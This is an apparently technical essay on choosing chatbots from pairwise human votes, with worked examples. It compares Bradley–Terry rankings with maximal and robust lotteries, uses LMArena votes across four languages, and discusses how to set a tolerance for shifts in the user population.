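Pr(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The leaderboard ranks models by the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Lee and Chen (2025) point out in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that this method assumes that if voters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C. Groups with different tastes can violate this assumption even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

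The ranking can mislead even without a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of the old result that, with unlimited votes, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average win rate against the opponents they meet. The order therefore depends on which other options are on the list.

Suppose voters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 75 to 25. If all pairs appear equally often, A ranks first with an average win rate of 60%, against 57.5% for B. If C's developer then adds a second, identical version of C, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63.3%, so B takes first place even though A still beats every other model head to head.

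How often this matters depends on the votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) searched older data from the site, then called Chatbot Arena, for triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of them. In another early set of Chatbot Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model studied, although the votes violated stricter transitivity assumptions. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if preferences are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. But real preferences aren't random, and a cycle among weak models doesn't affect the choice of the best one.

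### Margins and maximal lotteries

The alternative starts from a margin matrix, which has one entry for each pair of models:

Mᵢⱼ = (votes for i over j − votes for j over i) / (all votes for either)

A margin of 0.2 means model i wins 60% of the votes against model j, since the win rate is ½ + ½Mᵢⱼ. The entry for j against i is the same number with the opposite sign. If nobody has compared the two models, the entry is zero.

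LMArena (2025) also records ties and votes that both answers are bad, but the matrix omits them. If 15 voters prefer i, 5 prefer j and 80 see no difference, the margin is 0.5, the same as for a vote of 75 to 25. Margins also ignore the size of each win. In an example from *AnyRank* (2026), one policy scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70% of comparisons, although its average score is 0.70 and the second's is 0.85. *AnyRank* uses the example to criticize Bradley–Terry, but it applies equally to every method that starts from margins.

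Now treat the matrix as a game. The company chooses a lottery p, where pᵢ is the probability of drawing model i. A rival who knows p answers with the model that does best against it. The margin the company can count on is

v(p) = min over j of Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ

and a maximal lottery is a p that makes v(p) as large as possible. No lottery can have a value above zero, because the rival could copy it, and two identical lotteries tie on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that some lottery reaches zero. A maximal lottery therefore wins at least half the votes, on average, against any single model and any mixture of models.

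If one model beats each of the others (a Condorcet winner in voting theory), the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that model. In the earlier example, it picks A both before and after C is duplicated. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984.

### English and Spanish, worked by hand

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the effect of a changing population with three models and two groups of users, whose margins are:

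| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

A margin of 0.6 is a vote of 80 to 20. The groups disagree about only one pair, and if English speakers make up a share α of the population, model 1's margin over model 3 is

0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1)

When α is above ½, this is positive, model 1 beats both others, and the maximal lottery is model 1 alone. When α is below ½, the models form a cycle. The maximal lottery then ties with each of them:

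Against model 1: −0.6p₂ + 0.6(1 − 2α)p₃ = 0

Against model 2: 0.6p₁ − 0.6p₃ = 0

Against model 3: −0.6(1 − 2α)p₁ + 0.6p₂ = 0

The second equation gives p₁ = p₃ and the third gives p₂ = (1 − 2α)p₁. Since the probabilities add to one, the lottery is

(1, 1 − 2α, 1)/(3 − 2α)

With only Spanish speakers, the lottery gives each model probability ⅓. As α approaches ½ from below, the lottery approaches (½, 0, ½), and just above ½ it jumps to (1, 0, 0).

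Khalaf and colleagues take the example as evidence that maximal lotteries are brittle. The recommendation changes abruptly at α = ½, but performance changes only slightly. If a company picks model 1 alone because it expects an English share of 51%, and the share turns out to be 49%, model 1 loses to model 3 by a margin of 0.012, which is a win rate of 49.4%. More generally, one of their lemmas implies that when a share x of the population changes groups, a lottery's guaranteed win rate falls by at most x, so hedging is worthwhile only when the population might change a lot.

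### The robust lottery

A robust lottery has the best guaranteed margin when an adversary chooses both the rival model and the mixture:

V(p) = min over w in W(ρ) of min over j of Σᵢ pᵢM(w)ᵢⱼ

Here M(w) is the average of the groups' margin matrices, weighted by the shares in w. Setting ρ = 0 gives the maximal lottery for the observed mixture.

Suppose the observed English share is 0.55 and ρ = 0.1. With two groups, the total variation distance is the change in the English share, so that share can lie between 0.45 and 0.65. Model 1's margin over model 3 then lies between −0.06 and +0.18. Model 1 alone has a worst-case margin of −0.06, or a guaranteed win rate of 47%.

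Giving some probability to model 2 helps, because model 2 beats model 3 in both languages. The cost is that model 2 loses to model 1. With p₃ = 0, the two margins that matter are

Against model 1, on any mixture: −0.6p₂

Against model 3, at an English share of 0.45: −0.06p₁ + 0.6p₂

They are equal when 1.26p₂ = 0.06, so p₂ = 1/21. The lottery is (20/21, 1/21, 0), or about (0.952, 0.048, 0). Its worst margin is −0.6/21 = −1/35, which is a guaranteed win rate of 48.6%.

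No lottery does better, because the adversary can randomize too. It can play model 1 at an English share of 0.65 with probability 11/21 and model 3 at an English share of 0.45 with probability 10/21. Models 1 and 2 then each have an expected margin of −1/35 and model 3 has −0.094, so no mixture of the three can average more than −1/35.

The same calculation for other tolerances gives:

| ρ | Robust lottery | Guaranteed win rate | Model 1 alone |
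|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | (0.952, 0.048, 0) | 48.6% | 47% |
| 0.20 | (0.870, 0.130, 0) | 46.1% | 41% |
| 0.55 and above | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | 40% | 20% |

At ρ = 0.1, the hedge raises the guarantee by 1.6 points. If the English share stays at 0.55, the hedge guarantees 1.4 points less than the 50% that model 1 alone would have guaranteed.

The lottery gives model 2 to one user in 21, even though 80% of voters in each language prefer model 1 to model 2. Nobody gets model 3, which 80% of Spanish-speaking voters prefer to model 1. The lottery protects the company against a competitor who offers model 3, but it doesn't necessarily give Spanish speakers a model they like. If model 3 didn't exist, model 1 alone would be the robust choice at every tolerance. So a model with zero probability can still cause another model to be included in the lottery.

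### Why value and regret agree here

For every mixture, the best lottery has a value of zero. The regret of a lottery p on a mixture w is therefore the negative of its value there, and its worst-case regret is the negative of its worst-case value, −V(p). So the lottery with the highest worst-case value also has the lowest worst-case regret.

This depends on allowing lotteries over models. On a mixture where the models form a cycle, each model loses to at least one other, so the best single model has a value below zero. A company that must pick one model would measure regret from that lower benchmark, and the two rules could again disagree.

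A group with noisy outcomes can dominate a worst-case loss, as one transplant centre did in the altered kidney data. Here, given enough votes, noise in a group's votes instead reduces the protection the group gets from a robust lottery. If half the Spanish speakers voted at random, all the Spanish margins would shrink by half, and the adversary would gain less by adding Spanish speakers.

### The linear program

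Khalaf and colleagues show how to find a robust lottery with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. For a rival model a and a group k, let cₐₖ be the lottery's margin against a in group k. This is linear in the probabilities p. If every group has a share of at least ρ, the closed form from the total variation ball gives the worst mixture against a, and the guarantee t must satisfy

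t ≤ (average of cₐₖ on w0) − ρ × (largest cₐₖ − smallest cₐₖ)

for every rival a. The full program also covers larger tolerances. It chooses p and t together with a middle level μₐ and a limit λₐ for each rival, and an adjustment γₐₖ for each rival and group:

maximize t, subject to

t ≤ μₐ − 2ρλₐ + Σₖ w0ₖγₐₖ for every a

μₐ + γₐₖ ≤ cₐₖ for every a and k

−λₐ ≤ γₐₖ ≤ λₐ for every a and k

with no pᵢ or λₐ below zero and the probabilities adding to one.

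At small tolerances, the best μₐ is halfway between the lottery's highest and lowest group margins against a, and λₐ is half the spread between them. The term 2ρλₐ is then ρ times the spread, as in the closed form. At larger tolerances, the program lowers the top level, μₐ + λₐ, and caps any higher group margins at that level. This corresponds to the adversary removing all the weight from the best-served groups first.

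The two-language example provides a check. Against model 3, the lottery (20/21, 1/21, 0) has margins of 0.600 in English and −0.543 in Spanish, so the midpoint is 0.029 and half the spread is 0.571. The first constraint limits t to at most 0.029 − 0.2 × 0.571 + (0.55 − 0.45) × 0.571 = −0.029, which matches the −1/35 found by hand.

With m models and K groups, the numbers of variables and constraints in the program grow in proportion to mK. For 23 models and four languages, there are 162 variables and 300 constraints, not counting sign restrictions, which modern solvers can handle easily. An alternative is to write one constraint for each combination of a rival and a corner of the ambiguity set. With four languages and a small ρ, this takes 276 constraints and is just as easy to solve. With 100 groups, however, it would take 227,700 constraints, compared with about 6,900 for the program above.

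A company can add any linear constraint to the problem. For example, if it has a limited budget per million tokens, it can cap the lottery's expected price and solve again. Khalaf and colleagues did this for a range of budgets and found that the robust lottery had a much better worst-case win rate than the maximal lottery at the same cost.

### What the lottery does and doesn't preserve

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the worst-case formula is the only way to score lotteries that meets three requirements. The score must agree with v(p) when only one matrix is possible, change continuously with the ambiguity set, and use the lower of the two guarantees when an analyst is unsure which of two ambiguity sets is right. The last requirement already assumes a worst-case attitude, so anyone who rejects that attitude won't be persuaded by the theorem.

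If one model beats or ties with every other on every mixture in the ambiguity set, then offering that model alone is a robust lottery. It is the only robust lottery if the model also beats each rival outright on at least one of those mixtures. This property, called robust Condorcet consistency, follows from the ceiling at zero, because such a model guarantees a tie and no lottery can guarantee more. A company should therefore look for such a model before it considers hedging. Checking the corners of the ambiguity set is enough, because margins are linear in the mixture.

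Under weak-clone invariance, a developer gains nothing by filling the leaderboard with inferior copies. If someone adds variants of model i that do no better than i against any opponent on any mixture, then giving the variants' probability back to i turns any robust lottery for the longer list into a robust lottery for the original list. Bradley–Terry lacks this property, as the example with two copies of C shows. The property doesn't cover variants that do better than i against some opponent on some mixture, so a version tuned for Polish may be worse overall and still change the lottery.

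Robust lotteries lack population consistency, the property of maximal lotteries that a lottery maximal for two populations is also maximal for any blend of them. Khalaf and colleagues construct two ambiguity sets for which (0, ½, ½) is a robust lottery, with a guaranteed margin of −½ in both. They then average every matrix in the first set with every matrix in the second. For the combined set, (0, ⅓, ⅔) guarantees a margin of −⅓ (a 33% win rate), while (0, ½, ½) still guarantees only −½ (25%). Some matrices that had forced the even split now appear only averaged with matrices from the other set. Two regional teams could therefore reach the same hedge independently and find that it is not the best one for their merged service. If the teams did share a robust lottery, however, the best guarantee for the merged service is at least the average of their two separate guarantees.

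The last result concerns how many models a good lottery needs. For a small enough ρ, some lottery comes within ε of the best guaranteed margin while using no more than

max{ (8/ε²) log(4m), (32ρ²/ε²) log(8mK) }

models. The number grows only with the logarithm of the numbers of models and groups, and Khalaf and colleagues see this as support for the small lotteries they find in practice. At the size of their own leaderboard, however, the bound is empty. With 23 models and ε = 0.1, it allows more than 3,600 models, and even at ε = 1, the loosest value the theorem permits, it allows 36. A more useful explanation comes from linear programming. There is always an optimal lottery that uses no more models than there are combinations of rival and worst-case mixture that hold the guarantee down. In the two-language example there were two of these, and the lottery used two models.

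### What the votes showed

The LMArena release contains about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 models with enough direct comparisons and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes:

| Language | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 70.5% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 13.0% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 9.5% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 6.9% |

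These shares differ from the site's own mixture. According to LMArena, its recent users wrote in more than 100 languages, and just over half of the data was in English. Speakers of languages not included in these shares are outside the ambiguity set, even at ρ = 1.

The most disputed pairs have reversal rates of 42% to 47%, and the maximum possible rate is 50%. If a share s of a pair's votes comes from languages that prefer the first model, the published rate equals 2s(1 − s), which is highest when the two groups of languages have the same number of votes. A higher rate therefore means the two groups are closer in size, but it does not measure how strongly they disagree. A language that prefers a model by 51 to 49 counts as much as one that prefers it by 90 to 10, given the same number of votes.

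On the pooled votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every rival, so the maximal lottery was Gemini alone. At ρ = 1, the robust lottery drew Gemini 2.5 Pro with a probability of 36.3%, DeepSeek R1 with 29.7%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick with 27.4%, and Claude Opus 4 with 6.7%. Khalaf and colleagues report these win rates against the strongest rival in each language:

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Robust lottery, ρ = 1 |
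|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% |

Gemini won overall, but in each language at least one other model beat it. In Russian, one model won more than 70% of its votes against Gemini. The lottery raised the lowest win rate by 15 points and lowered the English and Polish rates by 3 to 4 points. On these numbers, the lottery is a good choice for anyone who might end up with mostly Russian-speaking users, though some of the Russian and Chinese margins are based on very few votes.

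At the 2025 list prices in the study, the lottery would have cost about $1.60 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini alone. Opus 4 accounts for about $1.00 of the $1.60 despite its small probability, because it cost $15 per million.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested the lotteries on held-out votes. They computed each lottery from 80% of the votes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 200 times. As ρ increased, the held-out win rate rose in the worst-served language and fell modestly in the best-served languages. For the population as a whole, the gap between training and test win rates shrank from about 6 points at ρ = 0 to about 2 at ρ = 1.

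The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than the held-out result. At ρ = 0, the training win rate is 50% because the lottery is maximal for exactly those votes, so a gap of 6 points means about 44% on new votes. At ρ = 1, the lottery is no longer optimized for the overall win rate, so its training win rate is lower. A smaller gap shows that the training win rate is a more reliable guide to new votes, but the lottery may do no better on them. The team found the same pattern in Search Arena, a set of about 24,000 votes on web-search answers from 13 systems.

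The choice of models was less stable than the win rates, despite the abstract's claim of "a stable set of top-performing models". In the repeated samples, OpenAI's o3 was among the models that gained probability as ρ rose, but it has none in the lottery computed from all the votes. Opus 4 is in that lottery but isn't among the seven models in the team's chart of the repeated samples. Several lotteries probably have almost the same guarantee, so small changes in the votes determine which one is best.

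All 23 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The site is now called Arena. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of the method, because the language groups' preferences among current models may differ in other ways or hardly at all.

### Would anyone want a random model?

The guarantee of 43.9% is an average over the speakers of a language and over the draw, so it doesn't apply to any particular user. A single model's win rate is also an average, and some Russian speakers surely liked Gemini best. But with a lottery, users' results depend on luck as well as taste. If the company draws once per user, two people with the same needs can permanently get models of different quality. If it draws again for every prompt, the luck evens out over time, but the assistant's style and abilities change from one question to the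 next.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest avoiding the draw by treating the lottery as a shortlist of top models. But the lottery's guarantee depends on drawing models with its probabilities, and a model used alone has only its own guarantee. In the two-language example, the shortlist at ρ = 0.1 consists of models 1 and 2, and a company that picked model 2 would have a guaranteed win rate of 20%. A shortlist makes more sense if users can choose from it themselves, which is closer to the approach in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026).

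Language is also a trait that a service can see in the prompt, so it could give each language its own lottery. The team computed these as well:

| Language | Maximal lottery for that language alone |
|---|---|
| English | Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, o4 Mini 20%, DeepSeek R1 5% |
| Polish | o3 100% |
| Russian | seven models, led by DeepSeek R1 with 31% |
| Chinese | Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) 27%, o3 17%, two others |

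Each of these guarantees 50% in its own language on the votes used to compute it, compared with about 44% to 45% for the robust lottery. Some of that advantage would disappear on new votes, particularly in Russian and Chinese. Even so, routing by language is the natural first choice for a company that can run several models, which a lottery also requires. The case for hedging is stronger when users differ in traits that the service can't observe or isn't allowed to use.

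### When pooled votes differ from a mixture of groups

The method assumes that the margin matrix of a population is the average of its groups' matrices, weighted by the groups' shares. Pooling all the votes doesn't necessarily produce that average. For a given pair of models, the pooled margin weights each language by its share of the votes on that pair:

pooled Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ (votes on i and j in group k / all votes on i and j) × Mᵢⱼ in group k

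The two are certain to agree only if every pair draws the same proportion of its votes from each language. Suppose English and Polish speakers each make up half of the users, but English speakers cast 90% of the votes on one pair. If the margin is +0.2 in English and −0.6 in Polish, the pooled margin is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.12, but the correct margin for this population is −0.20, so pooling the votes gives the wrong winner.

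Picking pairs at random prevents this as long as the same models are available throughout. But sites add and retire models, and LMArena's mix of languages changed from week to week. In the final data, English speakers cast 63% of the votes on Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4 Thinking, compared with 70.5% of all votes, though a pair this disputed isn't typical. When groups have labels, the problem is easy to fix by computing a matrix for each language first and then averaging the matrices with the chosen shares, as the linear program does.

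Voting conditions also differ within a language. About 30% of LMArena's votes come from later rounds of a conversation, in which both models usually receive the previous winner's answer as context. LMArena found that the Gemini models did worse in those rounds, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. If Russian speakers tend to have longer conversations, part of Gemini's weakness in Russian could come from its weakness in later rounds. An evaluator could check this by computing the Russian margins from first-round votes alone.

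Another problem is that the formula treats two models as tied if nobody in a language has compared them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) introduces NashEval, a method that estimates these missing margins instead. It predicts each margin from the context, such as the language or the prompt, then corrects the predictions using the votes people did cast and how likely each set of models was to appear. This correction makes the resulting lottery much less sensitive to small errors in the predictions. NashEval also adds a penalty, for example on lotteries that concentrate on few models. The penalty limits how far the lottery can move when the margins change, which removes jumps like the one at α = ½.

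NashEval computes a separate lottery for each context, so it suits routing better than hedging. It also requires that every relevant comparison have some chance of appearing in every context, and that the choice of which models to show within a context not depend on how people would vote. If a site never showed a model to Polish speakers, the method could only extrapolate from other languages.

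## How large a tolerance: the LMArena votes worked through

A robust lottery's guarantee holds only within the tolerance ρ, and there are two reasons to set ρ above zero. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The group shares in an evaluation come from a finite number of votes, so they differ a little from the shares in the population that the voters came from. The second is that the people who later use a system may differ from the people who tested it, and this can happen however many votes were collected.

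For the LMArena votes, sampling error justifies a ρ of about 0.01 to 0.02. Published usage data for ChatGPT show a shift of about 0.2 in one year.

### A tolerance for sampling error

Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for ρ in their Theorem 19. Let w* be the true mixture of the population that the voters came from and w0 the observed mixture in n votes from K groups. Pick a small error probability δ, set

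ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) log(2/δ))

(or 1, if the formula gives more) and compute the robust lottery around w0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ambiguity set contains w* and the lottery's regret on w* is at most 4ρ. Here, regret means how far the guaranteed margin falls below zero.

The proof has three steps. Write v(p, w) for the margin that lottery p guarantees against its strongest rival on mixture w.

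*Concentration of the shares.* The observed share of group k has a standard deviation of at most √(w*ₖ/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these add up to at most √(K/n) over all the groups, so the expected value of Σₖ|w0ₖ − w*ₖ| is no larger than that. Bad luck can push the sum higher, but a single vote changes it by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no single observation matters much. Here it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

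Σₖ |w0ₖ − w*ₖ| ≤ √(K/n) + √((2/n) log(2/δ)) = ρ

The total variation distance is half this sum, so w* is in the ambiguity set.

*Lipschitz bound.* A small change in the mixture can change a guarantee only slightly. Every margin lies between −1 and 1, so for any lottery p

|v(p, w) − v(p, w′)| ≤ Σₖ |wₖ − w′ₖ| = 2·TV(w, w′)

*Comparison with the best lottery.* Let p* be the maximal lottery for w*, so v(p*, w*) = 0. Any mixture in the ambiguity set is within ρ of w0, which is within ρ of w*, so the mixture is within 2ρ of w*. Therefore p* guarantees at least −4ρ everywhere in the set. The robust lottery has the best worst-case guarantee over the set, so it also guarantees at least −4ρ there, including on w*.

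For the LMArena votes, n = 37,109 and K = 4. With δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.0104 and 0.0141, so ρ ≈ 0.0245. The regret bound is 0.098 in margin, or 4.9 points of win rate. With 95% confidence, therefore, in the population the voters came from, the robust lottery wins at least 45.1% of votes against any rival.

### The same guarantee without hedging

Khalaf and colleagues call this a "theoretically principled way to select ρ". But the bound supports hedging only if the ordinary maximal lottery has a worse one. They don't compare the two, although their lemmas are enough to do so.

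Let p0 be the maximal lottery for the observed mixture, with no hedging. It guarantees a margin of zero on w0. One use of the Lipschitz bound gives

v(p0, w*) ≥ 0 − Σₖ |w0ₖ − w*ₖ| ≥ −0.0245

so its regret is at most 0.0245 in margin, or 1.2 points of win rate. That is a quarter of the theorem's bound for the robust lottery.

This is slightly unfair to the robust lottery, because the theorem's proof is loose in two places. The proof compares the robust lottery with p*, which can be 2ρ from the far side of the ambiguity set. Comparing it with p0, the centre of the set, halves the bound to 2ρ. The radius can also be halved, because the proof bounds the sum of the absolute errors by ρ, and total variation is half that sum. With a radius of 0.0122, the robust lottery's bound falls to 0.0245, the same as for p0.

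So within this radius, hedging can raise the guaranteed win rate by at most 1.2 points. In the two-language example, hedging would not raise it at all, because model 1 alone was the robust lottery for every tolerance up to 0.05. LMArena therefore has no practical reason to hedge against sampling error in the shares.

It matters more in small evaluations. With four groups and δ = 0.05, the figures are:

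| Votes | ρ in the theorem | Theorem's bound, robust lottery | Bound without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.211 | 42 points | 10.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.067 | 13.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 37,109 | 0.0245 | 4.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0047 | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

These figures assume that the votes are independent draws from one fixed population. LMArena's votes aren't, because some people vote many times and the mix of languages changed from week to week. If each person had cast ten votes, all in a single language, there would be only about 3,700 independent observations. The theorem's ρ would then be 0.077, and the bound without hedging would be 3.9 points.

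### The margins are noisier than the shares

Theorem 19 also treats each group's margins as known exactly. In the LMArena data, they are much less certain than the shares.

The pair with the highest rate of disagreement between languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 Thinking, has 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. If two models are about equally popular, the margin from n votes has a standard error of about 1/√n. For the five Chinese votes, that is 0.45, or 22 points of win rate. Even after weighting the four languages by their shares, the margin for this pair has a standard error of about 0.11, more than four times the 0.0245 that comes from uncertainty in the shares.

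This pair's vote counts aren't unusually low. The 23 models form 253 pairs, with an average of about 10 Chinese votes and 14 Russian votes per pair. Khalaf and colleagues smooth the counts with a constant of one. If that means adding one vote to each side, a 5–0 result becomes 6–1 and the margin falls from 1 to 0.71. Smoothing reduces noise, but it also pulls the margins of small groups towards a tie.

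Noise distorts the results most when someone looks for a model's strongest rival. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro were tied with all 22 rivals among Russian speakers and had 14 votes against each. Its lowest measured win rate would still average only about 25%, or 28% after smoothing. The reported figure of 28.6% is therefore weak evidence that Russian speakers prefer any other model to Gemini. However, Gemini may have more votes than the average model, which would make such a low figure less likely by chance.

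Testing on held-out votes only partly solves this. The held-out fifth of the Russian votes has about three votes per pair of models, so the lowest win rate over 22 rivals is still partly luck. A lottery over four models averages their noisy win rates against each rival, so its lowest win rate would look better than a single model's even if all the models were equally good. This averaging probably explains some of the held-out gain for the worst-served language.

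Khalaf and colleagues' general definition of an ambiguity set allows for errors in the margins, but their linear program and Theorem 19 cover only errors in the shares. Raising ρ is a poor substitute because it protects against there being more Russian speakers than expected, but not against misjudging what they like.

### When a handful of votes changes the winner

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how few votes it takes to change a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between the top models, changed the most influential votes first, and refitted the ranking to confirm the result.

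In an early Chatbot Arena data set with 57,477 votes on 64 models, deleting 5 votes, reversing 3 or adding 9 was enough to change the top model. Across seven data sets, which also included tennis and basketball results, changing fewer than 1% of the comparisons was often enough to alter the top places, the overall order or the confidence intervals. Some rankings were harder to change. The ranking from MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 human judgements of chatbot answers, took 46 reversals (1.4%) or 92 deletions (2.7%). When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to hold beyond the models' confidence intervals, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. Up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order.

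Whether changes are random or targeted matters for the choice of ρ. Five votes out of 57,477 is a total variation distance of less than 0.0001, so an adversary who could pick individual votes would overturn this ranking at almost any tolerance. An adversary who can only change the shares of whole groups is much weaker, because raising the share of Polish speakers gives more weight to all their votes, both for and against each model. Oren and colleagues had to group sentences by topic for the same reason.

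If five votes decide which model is first, the top two are practically tied, and picking the wrong one causes almost no regret. The result is more worrying as a warning about manipulation than as evidence about users' experience, and no tolerance on group shares can prevent manipulation.

### How far real populations move

Going from LMArena's language shares to equal shares would take a ρ of 0.455, because English would fall from 70.5% to 25%. This ρ is almost 19 times the tolerance in Theorem 19. Equal shares are an extreme case for a global service, but a company could easily see a shift half that size.

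More than half of ChatGPT's active users, for example, now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Lowering the English share from 70.5%, as in the LMArena sample, to below 50% requires a ρ of at least 0.2. The four-language sample has no votes in Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, the leading languages after English, so no tolerance covers them. Keeping only four of LMArena's languages raised the English share by nearly 20 points, so choosing which votes to keep can matter as much as a change of audience.

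The same population also drifts over time. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | −7 |
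| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | +5 |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% | +4 |

The last row covers everything outside the five named topics. The total variation distance is half the sum of 12 + 10 + 7 + 5 + 4 percentage points, or 0.19.

Other groupings give similar or larger distances. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, a distance of 0.20. The share of users with typically masculine first names fell from about 80% in the first months after ChatGPT's release to 48% in June 2025, a distance of 0.32 over about two and a half years. The age mix has changed more slowly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points within a year in France and Czechia, and by less in most other countries. Using only two age groups also understates the change, because it leaves out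 shifts within each group.

Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages fell mainly because existing users changed what they did, not because new users had different habits. An evaluator who grouped people by age or country would have missed most of this change, but one who grouped by task would have caught it.

Some of the drift came from changes to the product. Multimedia use jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have declined because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A company planning a launch like the April one knows more about next year's mixture than it could learn from past data.

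### Ways to choose the tolerance

A confidence region, as in Theorem 19, is right when future users will come from the same population as the voters, as with a leaderboard meant only to describe its own visitors. A company that expects its audience to change needs a larger tolerance. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the company can add the expected drift of 0.19 to the sampling radius of 0.012, which gives a tolerance of about 0.20.

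A company can estimate the drift from past data, as in the calculation from ChatGPT's topics. It can update that calculation with OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. This approach assumes that the next year will resemble earlier ones and that the grouping is comparable. A drift of 0.19 in the mix of topics doesn't imply the same drift in the mix of languages, because people change languages less readily than tasks.

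Where there is no history, differences between places can be used instead. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, tried this with data on 180,002 voters in Michigan. Before the August 2006 primary election, researchers had randomly sent each voter one of four letters or nothing. The strongest letter warned voters that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. Blanchet and colleagues trained decision trees to choose the best option for each voter, counting each vote as 1 and subtracting a penalty of 0.30 to 0.38 for the option used. They wanted a rule that would also work in a city for which they had no data.

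The LMArena study measured distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To choose a radius, it set aside a random 20% of the cities 100 times and estimated how far those cities' voters were from the others. The estimate had two parts: the difference in voters' characteristics and the difference in how similar voters responded. About 90% of the splits gave a radius below 0.2, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.32.

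To test the rules, Blanchet and colleagues left out each of the 101 cities in turn, trained on the other 100, and applied the result to the one left out. At a radius of 0.2, the average reward was close to that of the ordinary rule, and the reward at the 5th percentile of cities rose from −0.110 to −0.079. It rose to −0.068 at 0.3 and no further at 0.4. Results may have been better above 0.2 because the estimates came from pooling about 20 cities, which averages out their peculiarities, whereas each test city stood alone. Someone who wants protection for a single new site should measure how far single sites are from the rest. Blanchet and colleagues describe the choice of radius as "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure".

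A small sample from the target population can replace some of this guesswork. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, trained medical treatment rules for a range of tolerances, tested them on a few cases from the target population, and kept the rule that did best. In simulations with many target populations, rules with a fixed, large tolerance ranged from 37 points worse to 85 points better than the ordinary rule in relative regret. Using 50 randomized cases from the target to choose the tolerance changed that range to between 2 points worse and 82 points better. A second version of the method needs only the target patients' characteristics, not their outcomes, but it assumes that patients with the same characteristics respond to treatment as they did in the training data.

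Fifty votes would help less in choosing between good chatbots, because a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the robust lottery differ by only 3.5 points in English. Checking the languages of 50 prompts from the new service may be more useful. By the bound in the proof above, estimates of the four language shares from those prompts would have an expected total variation error of at most 0.14. A company could then centre the ambiguity set on these estimates and choose a smaller ρ.

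The break-even tolerance turns the problem around. Instead of choosing ρ first, the evaluator calculates the tolerance at which the decision would change and asks whether a shift of that size is plausible. For a model that beats every rival on the observed mixture, the worst-case formula gives

break-even ρ = (margin over the rival on w0) / (largest group margin − smallest group margin)

for each rival who wins in some group, as long as the group from which people leave is large enough. The smallest of these numbers is the tolerance at which the model first loses to someone, and hedging starts to pay. In the two-language example, model 1 beats model 3 by 0.06 overall, and its margin ranges from −0.6 to +0.6, so the break-even tolerance is 0.06/1.2 = 0.05, as before.

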